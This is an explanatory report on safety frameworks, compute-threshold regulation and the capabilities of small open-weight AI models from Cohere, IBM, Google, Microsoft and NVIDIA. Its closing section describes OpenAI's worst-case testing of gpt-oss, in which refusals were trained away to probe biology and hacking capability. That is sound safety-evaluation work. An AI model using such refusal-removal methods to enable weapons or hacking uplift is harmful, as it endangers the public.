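Cohere's next open release was smaller but aimed at a more sensitive skill. *North Mini Code* introduces a 30-billion-parameter model as the company's first open-source model for agentic coding, in which a model writes and edits software over many steps. Cohere promises strong performance on minimal hardware. Under the framework, the model's safety review would focus on whether it writes insecure code by accident, which is a real concern for its users. The framework doesn't require Cohere to check whether the model could find and exploit flaws in other people's code.

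### Last among twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, less than half the median, and Anthropic scored highest at 34%.

The researchers, most of them at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

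Much of the analysis part depends on whether a company pairs a measurable sign of danger with the level of protection that must be in place once a model shows it. The company should commit to pausing if it can't reach that protection. It should also state the risk tolerance behind each pair, meaning the most harm it will accept and at what probability. Cohere's framework has no such pair for severe risks. No company did well on this part. One that matched the best score on every criterion would have got only 28%, compared with 75% for governance.

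Stelling and colleagues also criticised the frameworks as a group for leaving unclear who has the final say and for lacking independent oversight. Cohere does name a final decision-maker, its chief scientist. But its modelling team carries out the final evaluation, and the framework doesn't describe a separate body that could overrule the decision to launch.

Cohere scored 8%, but a low score was almost guaranteed because the researchers measured how well companies plan for catastrophic risks, which Cohere had openly chosen not to make the focus of its framework. They also warn that a document may not reflect what a company does in practice. Cohere could have excellent controls on bias and data security and still come last. METR made a similar but milder point in March 2025, noting that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular domains. The three elements METR found in Cohere's framework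 were accountability, a plan for updating the policy, and security for model weights, although Cohere gives some of its weights away.

Cohere would most likely answer the criticism by repeating its framework's argument that the methods for judging catastrophic risks are not reliable enough to base a launch decision on. The company promised in 2025 to update the framework as practices developed, but it doesn't seem to have issued a new version. Its *Legal Terms & Policies* page still listed the framework in August 2026, and Cohere still calls version 1.0 the first published version.

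### No framework or no thresholds?

IBM has no score in that ranking because it has no framework to assess. Cohere published more than IBM but came last, so companies missing from such rankings may have disclosed even less than those at the bottom.

Cohere's document is more useful to an outsider than what IBM has published. A reader can see who approves a model, by what rule, and why Cohere sets catastrophic risks aside. Someone could also check part of the bright line by comparing published bias scores for two Command models. IBM has described its boards, principles and tools, but it hasn't published a release rule that an outsider could check it against.

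Both companies fall short of what they promised in Seoul. IBM didn't publish the safety framework it had promised. Cohere published one without the thresholds that were supposed to be its core, arguing that the science wasn't ready for them. Cohere is at least explicit about its position, but the position is awkward for a company that had promised nine months earlier to set thresholds.

The difference is smaller for a dangerous model. Neither company has committed to running a test that would reveal whether a future Granite or Command model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. If someone discovered that ability anyway, IBM's board or Cohere's chief scientist might well stop the release, but they would be relying on their own judgement rather than a published rule.

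On 29 October 2026, Cohere (2026) announced a funding round of up to 7 billion Canadian dollars, with the Canadian government among the investors. Its finance chief, Francois Chadwick, said some of the money would go towards the computing infrastructure needed to train "frontier-level enterprise models". If Cohere succeeds in training them, one could meet the Seoul definition, and Cohere's current framework has no additional step for such a model.

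IBM and Cohere could both start from *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, an example METR has drafted. METR offers it as an illustration, not a recommendation.

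## Do frontier AI laws in the EU, California and New York cover these models?

These laws mostly don't cover the models. California and New York regulate models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and no model in the five families appears to come close. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the Phi, Gemma and Granite models probably fall below it. By a rough estimate, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra is slightly below it, and Cohere's Command A could be on either side. The EU also imposes duties on models below its threshold, but these concern documentation and copyright, not weapons or hacking.

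### The three scope tests

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Their providers must evaluate them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model qualifies if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", which is close to the Seoul definition of frontier AI. Because regulators can't easily measure this, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise (Article 51, reproduced at ai-act-law.eu).

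The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads these rules. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold. The provider may argue that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, but it carries the burden of proof and must comply while the Commission decides. NVIDIA would have a fair argument for a model like Ultra, which trailed Chinese open models on most of NVIDIA's own published tests. It could not argue that safeguards had removed the risk, because the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model.

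The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria, listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters, data, compute, input and output types, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and reach in the EU market. A model is presumed to have high reach once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This measure suits an online service better than an open model, since a business that downloads Gemma doesn't have to register with Google.

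The EU's systemic-risk rules could reach a small model with a dangerous skill only if the European Commission chose to designate it. The Commission expects the level of "high-impact capabilities" to rise as models improve, much as the bar in the Seoul definition does. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel's members took office only in June 2026 and met in November to plan work on subjects including CBRN weapons, cyber risk and loss of control. The notice mentions questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents, but no designation of a smaller model.

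California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has a simpler test. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer's revenue affects its duties but not whether its model counts as a frontier model. "Large frontier developers", whose revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

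New York's RAISE Act now works almost the same way as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the rewrite removed the cost test and adopted California's $500 million revenue test for large developers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* also says the final version matches California's on which models it covers.

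Google has presumably trained Gemini models with more than 10^26 operations, which would make it a frontier developer in both states. That doesn't bring Gemma under either law, because the duties to assess and report apply only to the company's frontier models.

### What the EU requires below its line

The EU also has a much lower threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This is only a guide. A model above the threshold doesn't count if it can do just one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, and a model below it does count if it is unusually versatile.

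The provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties:

- keep technical documentation, including the results of its evaluations, and give it to the authorities on request
- give information to companies that build the model into their products
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from this duty and from the documentation duties. They must still provide a copyright policy and a training summary, because publishing weights reveals little about the data used to train the model.

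None of this requires a developer to test for dangerous capabilities. The closest requirement is to document evaluation results, and open models under a permissive licence are exempt. The exemption is based on the idea that open weights already provide transparency, but they reveal much more about a model's design than about what it could help someone do.

The exemption depends on the licence. The Commission requires that anyone be free to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and it says that non-commercial restrictions disqualify a model. Cohere's research weights therefore lose the exemption, while Command A+, under Apache 2.0, should qualify. This means Cohere will owe the authorities more documentation for Command A than for its stronger successor, though not yet. Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* notes that providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models on the market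 before August 2025. That grace period also covers Phi-4 and Phi-4-mini.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades the training summaries that companies publish. AIAL's *Phi-4* (2026) gave Microsoft's document a D for transparency and an F for usefulness, the lowest score among the summaries assessed up to that point. The document named no large public datasets and gave no details about synthetic data beyond confirming its use. Microsoft had published it well before the deadline, and AIAL was unsure whether it was meant as the official summary. AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026) gave Google a C on both measures, mainly because Google described its data in general terms where the EU's template calls for detail.

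Someone who modifies another developer's model can also become its provider. The Commission's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, the same fraction Microsoft uses in its framework. If the original compute is unknown, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. Microsoft adopted only the higher default, which for a small model is a hundred times the Commission's threshold.

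### Estimating a model's training compute

Developers rarely publish their training compute, but the rule of thumb behind the MAI-Thinking-1 estimate works for other models too:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train a model on each token. Running the model forward to make a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. The Commission gives the same formula for ordinary "dense" models, in which every parameter is active.

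Microsoft reports that Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and was pre-trained on about 10 trillion tokens. That implies about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP of pre-training compute (6 × 14 billion × 10 trillion), about a twelfth of the EU threshold and less than a hundredth of the American one.

The Commission's other method multiplies the number of processors by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Microsoft says it trained Phi-4 on 1,920 NVIDIA H100 processors for 21 days. If they achieved half their peak speed, the share the Commission assumes in its examples, the total would be 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the first estimate. They probably achieved closer to a quarter. Outsiders clearly can't match the 30% accuracy the Commission expects of providers' own estimates, but Phi-4 falls far below the threshold by either method.

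The table applies the token formula to one or more models from each family. The last column gives the number of tokens that would bring a model to the EU threshold, which is useful where the token count is unknown.

| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | About 10 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 119 trillion |
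| Granite 3.0 8B | 8.1 billion | 12 trillion | 5.8 × 10^23 | 206 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | Roughly 20 trillion | 7 × 10^24 | 30 trillion |
| Gemma 4 31B | At most 31 billion | Unknown | Unknown | At least 54 trillion |
| Granite 4.2 30B | At most 30 billion | Unknown | Unknown | At least 56 trillion |
| Command A+ | 25 billion | Unknown | Unknown | 67 trillion |
| Command A | At most 111 billion | Unknown | Unknown | At least 15 trillion |

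The Commission's annex includes calculations for several unnamed language models trained on 3.3 to 36 trillion tokens, which gives a sense of what token counts are plausible. At 36 trillion tokens, the Gemma, Granite 4.2 and Command A+ models would all come to about two-thirds of the EU threshold or less, but Cohere's research model, Command A, would come to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well over it. At 10 trillion tokens, the number used to train Phi-4, Command A would be under the threshold. Without its token count, outsiders can't tell whether the EU presumes that Command A has systemic risk.

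The same annex shows that the smallest models can fall below even the lower threshold. One example has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, the figures Microsoft published for Phi-3-mini. Its training compute is about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, so it would not count as a general-purpose model under the Commission's indicative test. Another example has only a billion parameters but took about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly as much as Phi-4, so a model's size is a poor guide to its training compute.

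### How a 550-billion-parameter model stays under the line

Ultra's estimate depends heavily on its mixture-of-experts design. Counting only the 55 billion active parameters gives 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Counting all 550 billion would give 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than six times the threshold.

The lower figure is the right one. The Commission's formula uses total parameters, but the Commission offers it only for dense models. Its general rule is to count the operations computers perform in training, and they perform none for the parameters a token skips. Developers choose this design because it gives a model more capacity for the same compute, so the saving isn't a loophole. But it means that two models with the same training compute can differ tenfold in size, and they often differ in ability too. If the Commission considered designating such a model, it could take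 total parameters into account, since that is the first criterion in the annex.

The compute estimate for Ultra covers only pre-training. Another 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the pre-training figure, would take it over the threshold. Whether Ultra exceeds the threshold depends on how much of its later reinforcement learning and distillation counts toward the total.

### What counts, and what doesn't

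For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning and the compute that updates the model during reinforcement learning. It excludes compute used to test a finished model or to train a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. For the 10^23 threshold, providers count only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters.

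The compute used to generate synthetic training data counts towards the 10^25 threshold unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes data the provider discarded, so if it generated 100 samples and trained on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other material online. NVIDIA publishes much of its training data, and the compute for any synthetic data it releases drops out of its total. A more open developer can therefore stay below the threshold with an amount of compute that would put a less open one over it.

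In distillation, the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count, even though that training produced the skill being passed on. Suppose a company trains a flagship with 10^26 FLOP, has it write a trillion tokens, and trains a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens that include them. Training the small model takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Writing a token takes only the forward pass, about two operations per active parameter, so a flagship with 200 billion active parameters would use about 4 × 10^23 FLOP to write the data. The counted total is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a ninth of the EU threshold.

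In its guidelines, the Commission treats all of a provider's development after a large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary between models. On a broad reading, a small model that Google distilled from Gemini might count as a continuation of Gemini. That seems unlikely for a model with its own pre-training run, such as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

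New York's law originally covered distillation explicitly. According to a client alert on JD Supra, it applied to a smaller model that a developer had trained on a frontier model's outputs to reach similar capabilities, if the compute for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. A Gemma model distilled from Gemini might have met that test, though the meaning of "similar capabilities" would have been open to dispute. Cooley confirms that the 2026 amendment removed the clause. California's definition includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention teacher models or synthetic data, so neither state now has a rule aimed at distilled models.

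### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for compute thresholds because compute correlates with capability, is easy to measure, and can be estimated before training. They also argued that outsiders can verify it and that companies can't easily avoid a threshold without giving up performance. But they recommended thresholds only as a first filter for finding models that need closer scrutiny. They didn't claim that models below the threshold were safe, and they wanted regulators to combine compute with other measures when deciding what safeguards a model needed.

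Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, criticized the idea the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that policymakers overestimated how well anyone could predict which abilities would appear at which scale. Small models were already outperforming much larger ones from a year or two before. She thought that if governments used compute at all, they should adjust the thresholds as the field changed and make them part of a wider index of risk.

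Hooker disagrees with Heim and Koessler less about the facts than about how much the compute filter's mistakes matter. A regulator who accepts Heim and Koessler's case still needs some way to catch a dangerous model that used little compute. The EU can do this by designating the model, but the definitions in California and New York have no equivalent. Hooker's criticism is therefore strongest against the American laws, especially for distilled models, where most of the relevant compute went into a different model.

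The debate in Europe has since shifted to whether the threshold is too low. In July 2025, experts who had helped draft the EU's code of practice for these models urged the Commission to raise it, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to spare their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most cited researchers, supported revising it too. By April 2026, tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold within months, and the Commission still hadn't committed to changing it, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

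Raising the compute threshold would subject fewer unremarkable models to the strictest rules, but it would do nothing about capable models that used little compute. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) raised that concern, listing efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning as threats to compute thresholds. A capability test would address it, and the Commission has left itself room to add benchmarks, but it doesn't seem to be in a hurry. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports, from an internal note seen by MLex, that the Commission made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year and put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. If the review set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, like California's, Ultra would have a wide margin, and Command A would fall below the threshold even if Cohere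 had trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

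## How close have small open models come to the frontier?

Google's Gemma 4 31B was probably the strongest of the five companies' small models when it came out. On tests of knowledge, mathematics and short coding problems, it scores about as well as the leading closed models did eight to twelve months before its release. It is much further behind on long projects that require software tools. Google doesn't define how close an exempt model may come to Gemini, and the American laws don't measure capability at all, so the gap between small open models and the frontier determines how capable an unreviewed model can be.

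### What Gemma gained in a year

Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 and the first Gemma 4 models in April 2026. Google DeepMind compares the two generations on the Gemma 4 model card.

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | 78.8% | 84.3% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 20.8% | 77.5% | 89.2% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (short coding problems) | 29.1% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
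| Codeforces (competitive programming rating) | 110 | 1659 | 2150 |
| Tau2 (customer service with software tools) | 16.2% | 69.0% | 76.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools (expert questions) | Not given | 5.2% | 19.5% |

GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. A Codeforces rating of 110 is near the bottom of the scale, and 2150 is in the band the site calls "master". Even Gemma 4 E2B, which has the equivalent of 2.3 billion parameters and can run on a phone, scored 43.4% on GPQA, slightly more than Gemma 3 27B.

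These comparisons somewhat favor Gemma 4 because it has a reasoning mode, in which it writes out long working before it answers, and Gemma 3 does not. Part of the gain therefore comes from letting the model think for longer.

Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) helps to separate the effect of longer thinking from that of other improvements. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis scored the models on its Intelligence Index, which combines benchmarks the company runs itself. Gemma 3 27B scored 10, while Gemma 4 31B scored 32 with reasoning off and 39 with it on. By that measure, 22 of the 29 points gained came from improvements other than longer thinking. Thinking may well account for a larger share of the gain in mathematics, where working through steps helps most, but Google didn't publish Gemma 4's scores without it.

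### Which closed models Gemma 4 has caught

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, records a GPQA score of 84% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March 2025. Gemma 4 31B matched that score on 2 April 2026, a year and a week later. Artificial Analysis ran the test independently and got 86% for Gemma. By that score, the gap is about nine months, because the first closed model in Epoch's records to pass 86% was Grok 4, in July 2025. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released about fifteen months earlier.

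The gap is similar on a composite index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defined an open model's gap as the time since any closed model first reached the same index score. By that definition, Gemma 4 31B was eight to eleven months behind. On the index Artificial Analysis used in April 2026, the best closed model at the end of April 2025 scored 35, and GPT-5 scored 39 on its "low" reasoning setting when it came out that August. Gemma matched GPT-5's score on "low", but GPT-5 scored higher on other settings, including 42 on "medium".

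The gap was larger on harder material. The best closed models scored 57 on the index when Gemma 4 came out. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemma 4 31B scored 19.5%, about half the 37.7% that NVIDIA listed for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much larger open model. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored less than six points below the 31B model on GPQA, but its score on Humanity's Last Exam was about a quarter of the 31B model's.

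Closed models have also improved since April. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model it released in September 2026 scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Google's model card for Gemma 4 has no result for that test.

### Two estimates of the lag

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method. Epoch's researchers fit three quantities to a large table of results:

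predicted score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A single capability scale can't show that a model is strong at code and weak at biology, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses one for simplicity and reports that its results agree with expert opinion.

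To measure the lag, Edwards and Emberson took the best open model available on each day and found the latest date on which it would have been roughly level with the best closed model. They counted it as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of simulations that allowed for uncertainty in the scores, which is a generous rule. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which had come out five months earlier. The uncertainty ranges of Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap widely, so the rule may well have treated them as level. When Edwards and Emberson required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

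Epoch AI's latest estimate for small models dates from August 2025, when Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson calculated that models able to run on a single gaming graphics card trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. Epoch's *Open-weight models*, which lists its work on the subject, includes no newer estimate.

Somala and Emberson first worked out which models would fit on a graphics card. They estimated the memory a model needs as 0.54 bytes per parameter for the compressed weights, plus about 6.6 gibibytes for the text the model is working on and 2 for other software. By that formula, Gemma 4 31B needs about 24 gibibytes, too much for NVIDIA's RTX 4090 (about 22) but not for the RTX 5090 (30). They then fitted one trend line to the best small open models and another to the best models overall, and measured the average distance between the lines.

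| Measure | Average lag of models that fit on one card |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (human preferences) | 12.4 months |

Small open models had the longest lag behind the frontier on human preference, but they were also catching up fastest there, gaining about 125 rating points a year compared with 80 for the frontier.

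The two estimates differ mainly because of model size. Artificial Analysis reported in April 2026 that the three best open models each had at least a trillion parameters, more than thirty times as many as Gemma 4 31B. Those models are too large to fit on a gaming card. The four-month figure therefore describes models like Kimi K2.6. Epoch hasn't scored Gemma 4 31B on its index.

The two estimates also cover different periods and define catching up differently. On the stricter definition, open models of any size lag by six months, which is at the lower end of the range for small ones. Small models are improving quickly, but the frontier is too. There is little sign that the gap is closing, since Gemma 4's lag of eight to twelve months falls within Epoch's range from a year earlier.

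### How a small model gets better

Distillation has produced some of the largest gains. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA. DeepSeek trained a version of it on the outputs of R1, its much larger reasoning model, and Epoch AI lists that version, which has the same number of parameters, at 62%. When the EU calculates a distilled model's training compute, it does not count the compute used to train the larger model.

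Developers also use models to write training data from scratch, a method Microsoft has relied on for its Phi models. Phi-4, which Microsoft trained partly on synthetic data, scored 57.5% on GPQA, while its predecessor, Phi-3 Medium, scored 33%. Both have about 14 billion parameters. Microsoft also changed other parts of the training, so the gain can't all be attributed to synthetic data.

Microsoft then trained Phi-4 to reason at length, and the resulting Phi-4 Reasoning Plus scored 68.9% in April 2025. The effect of this training is hard to separate from that of distillation, because a student model that copies a reasoning model also learns to reason at length. DeepSeek's version of Qwen probably gained from both.

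Better architecture lets a model do more with the same amount of computing. Gemma 4 26B A4B is a mixture-of-experts model that has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion per token. Google DeepMind says it runs almost as fast as a 4-billion-parameter model. It scored 82.3% on GPQA, while the dense Gemma 4 E4B, which takes about as much computing to run, scored 58.6%. The gap was smaller but still large on Artificial Analysis's index, where they scored 31 and 19.

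Small models also improve when developers train them on far more data. Epoch found that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open language models had grown about threefold a year since 2022. Recent models had been trained on around twenty times as much data per parameter as the 2022 Chinchilla study recommended for getting the most from a fixed training budget. A developer that expects people to run a model millions of times may prefer to spend more on training to get a smaller model.

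Finally, a user can use more computing for each answer. Turning on Gemma 4 31B's reasoning mode raised its index score from 32 to 39, but the model wrote 5.5 times as many tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B gained 5 points while writing about four times as many. This extra computing is getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold a year because of better hardware, better algorithms and economic forces.

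Capability that comes from longer thinking is awkward to review in an open model, because the developer sets the thinking time during testing but anyone who downloads the model can change it afterwards.

### Why the scores may flatter small models

A model can do well on a public benchmark because its training data included the questions or its developer tuned it towards that kind of question. Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag behind the frontier may be somewhat longer than Epoch measured.

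Private tests support the warning. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. It cautions that part of the difference may arise because people running private tests often use outside companies to serve the open models, and those companies may serve them badly. Epoch also found a longer lag, about seven months, on one of its own unusual tests, in which models interpret photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly.

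Contamination probably doesn't explain Gemma 4's mathematics result. Google's pre-training data for the model stops in January 2025, a year before the AIME 2026 contest. Later stages of training could have used more recent material, but there was little time to collect it between the contest and the model's release in April. The GPQA score is easier to doubt because those questions had been public for years. The independent run used the same questions, so it can't rule out contamination.

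Another weakness of GPQA is that the best models have little room left to improve on it. GPT-5 scored 85% in August 2025, so a model that scores 84% looks close to the frontier even if the leaders are far ahead on harder problems. VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index for this reason, which lowered the top score from 73 to 50.

Artificial Analysis has since changed the index again. Its methodology now describes nine tests, which do not include GPQA, AIME, MMLU-Pro or LiveCodeBench. About 60% of the score comes from tasks in which a model works as an agent, such as repairing open-source software or running scientific analyses from a command line. One of these tests, which counts for 15% of the score, gives a model up to 500 steps to complete a task from a simulated business project lasting several weeks.

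On this kind of index, Gemma 4 31B scored 4 in mid-November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B (Reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. The median for open models of similar size was 8, and Meta's low-cost Muse Ember scored 36 that month. Gemma 4 had scored 39 in April. Its score fell because the tests became much harder, and most of them now require sustained work.

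Two small models could differ a good deal in ability and both score zero on the business projects. Artificial Analysis converts a model's rating on these projects into credit by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, and a model rated 500 or below earns nothing. GPT-5.5 at a medium setting has a fixed rating of 1,000, so it earns a quarter of the available credit.

Gemma 4 is weak at some agent tasks but not all of them. In April it solved 36% of the problems in Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of command-line tasks, while GPT-5 on its low setting solved 27%. It did far worse than GPT-5 on factual recall. Artificial Analysis's recall test deducts points for wrong answers, so a score below zero means more wrong answers than right ones. Gemma 4 31B scored −45 and GPT-5 on low scored −10.

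Artificial Analysis attributes such results to size, because larger models can store more facts. However, the smallest Gemma 4 models did better than the largest, with −20 for E4B and −24 for E2B, probably because they declined to answer more often. Longer thinking helps little with facts the model never learned, but connecting it to a search engine can make up some of the difference. With search, Gemma 4 31B's result on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 19.5% to 26.5%.

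### How the other families compare

Artificial Analysis has independently scored four of the five families, but on different versions of its index, so each score in the table is comparable only with the reference score in the same row.

| Model | Index score | Date of scale | Reference score on the same scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | April 2026 | 57 (best closed models) |
| Nemotron Cascade 2 30B | 28 | April 2026 | 57 (best closed models) |
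| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | About 24 | April 2026 | 57 (best closed models) |
| Phi-4 | 28 | August 2025 | 69 (GPT-5) |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 11 | September 2026 | 15 (best open model under 4 billion parameters) |

Phi-4 looks level with the Nemotron model above it only because the 2025 scale gave higher scores. Gemma 3 27B scored 25 on that scale but 10 in April 2026. Phi-4 would probably have scored near 10 as well, well behind both Nemotron models, as expected for a model from December 2024.

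Artificial Analysis (2026) gave a score of 11 to the smallest Granite 4.2 model, which has a tenth as many parameters as the largest, so that score is a poor guide to the performance of IBM's best model. The two Nemotron models also have only about 3 billion active parameters each, and NVIDIA's much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra is far stronger than either.

No comparable index score seems to be available for Command. The Decoder's report on Command A+ gives 25% on Terminal-Bench Hard, below the 36% that Artificial Analysis measured for Gemma 4 31B. If the two tests used the same setup, Command A+, with 218 billion parameters, did worse on this command-line benchmark than Gemma, with 31 billion.

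None of the five companies makes the strongest small open model. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranks Nanbeige4.3-33B and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B highest. Human raters have not always agreed with such rankings. On a chart from Google DeepMind, Gemma 4 31B was rated 1451 and Qwen3.5 27B was rated 1404, although Qwen scored three points higher on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index.

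## What do tests of dangerous capabilities in small open models show?

Small open models can carry out simple hacking tasks by themselves and contain a good deal of knowledge about hazardous biology. None of the published results below shows that such a model helps a novice do dangerous laboratory work. Most of the models tested came from Alibaba and OpenAI, so the results are mainly indirect evidence about Gemma, Phi, Granite, Nemotron and Command.

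Gemma 4 has caught up with the closed models of 2025 on general benchmarks, but these don't establish whether a model has dangerous capabilities. A high score on graduate-level science questions, for example, only suggests that a model might help with a weapon. Tests aimed at severe harm also vary in how much they prove. A quiz about pathogens measures what a model knows. To find out whether that knowledge gives anyone uplift, researchers have to compare the work of people with and without access to the model, which is slow and expensive. Hacking is easier to test because the model can do the work itself inside a simulated network.

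### How OpenAI reviewed gpt-oss

OpenAI, one of the original Seoul signatories, has published a far more thorough review of an open model than any of the five companies has. It released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 117 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active, and fits on one graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model has 21 billion parameters and needs as little as 16 gigabytes.

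OpenAI's safety framework defines a High level in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could already get. OpenAI's staff tested gpt-oss-120b as released and found it below the High thresholds in all three. They then tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it.

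Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, explained why this second step matters. They criticised developers of recent open models, including Gemma, for estimating harm from how often a model refuses unsafe prompts. This method tests only the released version, and users can easily remove its refusals.

OpenAI therefore trained two worst-case versions of gpt-oss-120b and kept both private. One no longer refused requests and was as capable in biology as the researchers could make it, and the other specialised in hacking. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a seven-figure dollar computing budget who could not train such a model from scratch. They made no version for self-improvement because they thought extra training was unlikely to bring the model close to High in that area.

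In biology they compared the models with human experts.

| Test | Expert baseline | Result for gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Worst-case version above the experts; released version refuses |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (experts' consensus) | Between the two |
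| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | 40% (average) | Above |
| Finding errors in published protocols, 108 open questions | 42% (median) | Below |
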